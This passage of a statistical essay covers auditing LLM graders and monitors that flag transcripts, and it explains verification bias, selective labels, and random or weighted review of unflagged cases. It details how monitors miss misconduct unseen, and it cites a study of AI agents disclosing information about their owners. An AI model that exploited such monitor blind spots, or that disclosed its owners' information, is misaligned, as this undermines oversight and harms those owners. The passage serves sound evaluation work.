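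The auditor can also test whether the true-positive rates differ. Among the known true cases, A alone flagged 5 and B alone flagged 15, so McNemar's statistic is 5.0, which is large enough to reject equality. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is the square root of (5 + 15)/(40 × 50), or 0.1, so the ratio's 95% confidence interval is about 0.66 to 0.97. None of this works if reviewers investigate only A's flags, because they would not find the 15 true cases that only B caught.

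Estimating the missing total from the overlap gives too low a figure, because LLM graders tend to miss the same cases, which increases the overlap. If their misses were independent, there would be about 40 × 50/35 = 57 true cases, and only about two would have been missed by both graders. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* describes the same problem with two kinds of scan for lung cancer. In a hypothetical example, 21 of 82 patients had two negative scans and no biopsy, so the true-positive and false-positive rates could not be estimated.

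Calibration checks have a similar limit. If reviewers investigate every case that B scores above 0.6, they can check B's calibration on those scores. For lower scores, the check is misleading if reviewers investigate only the cases that A flags. In the two-signal example, suppose A reads the transcript and flags the cases it scores 0.7, while B reads the notes. The event is true in 30% of all the cases that B scores 0.3, but in 50% of those that A flags. An auditor who used only the reviewed cases would wrongly conclude that B is miscalibrated.

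ExpertTest has no power if the grader under test gives only verdicts and its own flags decide which cases reviewers investigate. Every judgement with a known outcome is then a flag, so swapping two of them changes nothing. The hospital study by Alur and colleagues did not have this problem because it also had outcomes for patients sent home. If the grader gives scores instead of verdicts, the test can still detect a hidden input that affects how the grader orders the cases above its threshold.

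### Correcting for unreviewed cases

Medical statisticians call the resulting error verification bias. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives an example with 1,000 people, of whom 100 have a disease. A test detects 80 of them and wrongly flags 90 healthy people. Doctors verify all 170 positive results but only a tenth of the 830 negative ones, and find two missed cases. Among the people they verified, the test appears to catch 80 of 82 diseased people (98%) and to clear 81 of 171 healthy ones (47%). The true figures are 80% and 90%. The share of positive results that are correct is 47% both among the verified people and among all 1,000, because doctors verified every positive result.

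Begg and Greenes (1983) correct the bias by applying the rates found among verified cases to everyone with the same test result. In the example, 2 of the 83 verified negatives had the disease, which implies 20 among all 830. The corrected true-positive rate is therefore 80/(80 + 20), or 80%.

The correction can change the conclusion. Alonzo applies it to a study of stress echocardiography, a heart scan, in which 78 of 487 patients had the definitive test for coronary artery disease. The correction lowered the scan's estimated true-positive rate from 74% to 24% and raised the estimated share of healthy patients it cleared from 65% to 94%.

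These corrected figures assume that, among patients with the same scan result, the decision to verify was unrelated to whether they were ill, which is doubtful here. Only 28 of 407 patients with a negative scan had the definitive test, and their doctors may have had other reasons for concern. If so, disease was less common among the other 379, and 24% is too low. The same problem arises when staff investigate an unflagged transcript because something about it looked odd.

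Without that assumption, the auditor can calculate bounds by considering every possible outcome for the unverified cases, as Kosinski and Barnhart (2003) do. For the heart scan, the true-positive rate could be anywhere from 43/437 (10%) to 73/88 (83%). This range is very wide, but it is still informative when combined with the range for the other rate, because no assignment of outcomes to the 409 unverified patients gives both uncorrected figures, 74% and 65%, at once.

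Researchers who study courts, lending and hiring call the problem selective labels. A judge who detains a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have reoffended if released. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for sample selection often fail even when the data include everything that influenced the decisions. Reweighting reviewed cases to represent the others fails under a strict flagging threshold, because it requires every kind of case to have some chance of review and cases below the threshold have none.

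*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise gives exact estimates only when there is this overlap and selection does not depend on hidden factors. If the person selecting cases may have seen more than the record contains, it gives only a range of possible values. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) considers a model whose score determines which outcomes its operator sees, and whose decisions may change how people behave. A developer that retrains a monitor only on cases the monitor flagged is in a similar position, because the training data contain none of the cases it missed.

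Having several decision-makers can help. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that a case one decision-maker leaves unlabelled might have been labelled by another. Suppose a developer randomly assigns transcripts to a strict monitor or a lenient one. If reviewers find true cases in 2% of the strict monitor's transcripts and 3% of the lenient one's, then at least 3% of the pool are true cases, apart from sampling error. The strict monitor therefore catches at most two thirds of them. A lower limit on that share would require outcomes for cases that even the lenient monitor passes.

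### Reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases

The most direct remedy is to send a random sample of unflagged cases to both graders and to human reviewers. The sample shows which cases B flags and A passes, what low scores mean, and how many true cases both graders miss. It can also make the feasibility test much stronger. In the earlier example with scores of 0.9 and 0.01, suppose B scores 30 of 300 sampled cases 0.01 and the rest 0.001. B would then score only about a tenth of the pool 0.01, so the flagged share needed to refute a shared prior would fall from 1.1% to about 0.11%, before allowing for sampling error.

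Estimating missed cases takes a much larger sample when true cases are rare. If a random sample of *m* cases contains no true ones, the 95% upper limit on the share of true cases is about 3/*m* (the rule of three). Suppose the graders flag 1,000 of 100,000 transcripts and reviewers confirm 400 of the flags. The table shows what the auditor can conclude after reviewing a random sample of the other 99,000 and finding no true cases.

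| Unflagged cases reviewed | Upper limit on true cases missed | Lower limit on the graders' combined true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,970 | 12% |
| 300 | 990 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 297 | 57% |
| 3,000 | 99 | 80% |

Even good graders will often not produce such a clean result. If they missed only 50 true cases, their combined rate would be 89%, but a sample of 3,000 would still contain at least one of the 50 about 78% of the time. When the sample contains misses, the relative standard error of the estimated total is about one divided by the square root of the number found. A relative standard error of 20% therefore requires finding about 25 misses, which takes about 25,000 reviews if one unflagged case in 1,000 is true.

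Small samples can produce very unstable estimates. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an example in which 100 of 500 patients have abnormal scans and doctors biopsy 40 of the other 400. The corrected true-positive rate is 77% if two of those 40 biopsies find disease, 87% if one does, and 100% if none do. They also cite a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected rate of 100%. A single missed case among the women examined would have reduced it to 70%.

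### Random review in AI evaluation

*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) checked an LLM classifier that looked for posts in which AI agents disclosed information about their owners. People read a random sample of 361 unflagged posts and found 6 disclosures. The paper calls 6/361, or 1.7%, the false negative rate, but it is the share of unflagged posts that contained a disclosure. The false negative rate is the share of all disclosures that the classifier missed, which can be high even when few unflagged posts contain a disclosure.

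The distinction matters because the pool is large. The paper reports 34,987 unflagged posts, which would imply about 580 missed disclosures, with a 95% interval of roughly 200 to 1,250. If the classifier had correctly flagged 1,000 disclosures, missing 580 would be a false negative rate of 37%. The paper also describes the 361 posts as 0.1% of the pool, although they are 1% of 34,987. If the percentage is right and the pool size is wrong, the estimate rises to about 6,000 missed disclosures.

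*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) had people review some verdicts from LLM judges that checked answers against source documents. By the rule of three, the judges missed errors in at most about 10% of the kind of unflagged answers reviewed. This limit can't be applied to all unflagged answers, because the researchers chose cases from particular categories, with a cap on each. They describe the review as an audit of mechanisms, not an estimate of prevalence. People also checked 25 apparent false alarms. In 22 of them, the judge had found a real error that the answer key did not cover, and none of the other three was clearly a mistake by the judge.

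### Sampling near misses more often

Reviewers can find more misses by sampling high-scoring unflagged cases more often. The auditor can still estimate the total number missed if every unflagged case has a known chance of selection above zero, by weighting each reviewed case by one divided by that chance. Suppose 80 of 100 missed cases are among the 4,000 just below the threshold, and the other 20 are among the remaining 95,000. A simple random sample of 3,000 estimates the number missed with a standard error of about 57. Taking 1,000 from the first group and 2,000 from the second reduces the standard error to about 34. Taking all 3,000 from the first group would find more misses but give no information about the other 20.

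*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. The system samples posts with probabilities that depend on their view counts and a risk score, labels them with an LLM, and uses weights to correct for the unequal probabilities. Using the risk score increased the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy.

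Relying too heavily on the risk score to select posts makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation with 10,000 sampled posts, Dobi and colleagues found that making the chance of selection proportional to the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Making it proportional to the fourth power of the score produced an interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because a few low-scoring posts then had very large weights.

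The reviewer's own errors also matter more when violations are rare. If the reviewer flags a share *r* of true cases and a share *f* of false ones, and a share θ of cases is true, the measured share is

*r*θ + *f*(1 − θ).

With θ and *f* both at 0.1% and *r* at 90%, the measured share is 0.19%, almost double the correct figure. Subtracting *f* and dividing by *r* − *f* recovers 0.1%, but the auditor needs accurate values for both *r* and *f*. Dobi and colleagues estimate them by sending a random part of the same sample to human reviewers, since a more convenient set of test cases could have different error rates. They also have experts check the most influential positives before they accept a sudden rise as real. An auditor of rare misconduct can have a second person check every positive in the sample, because there will be so few.
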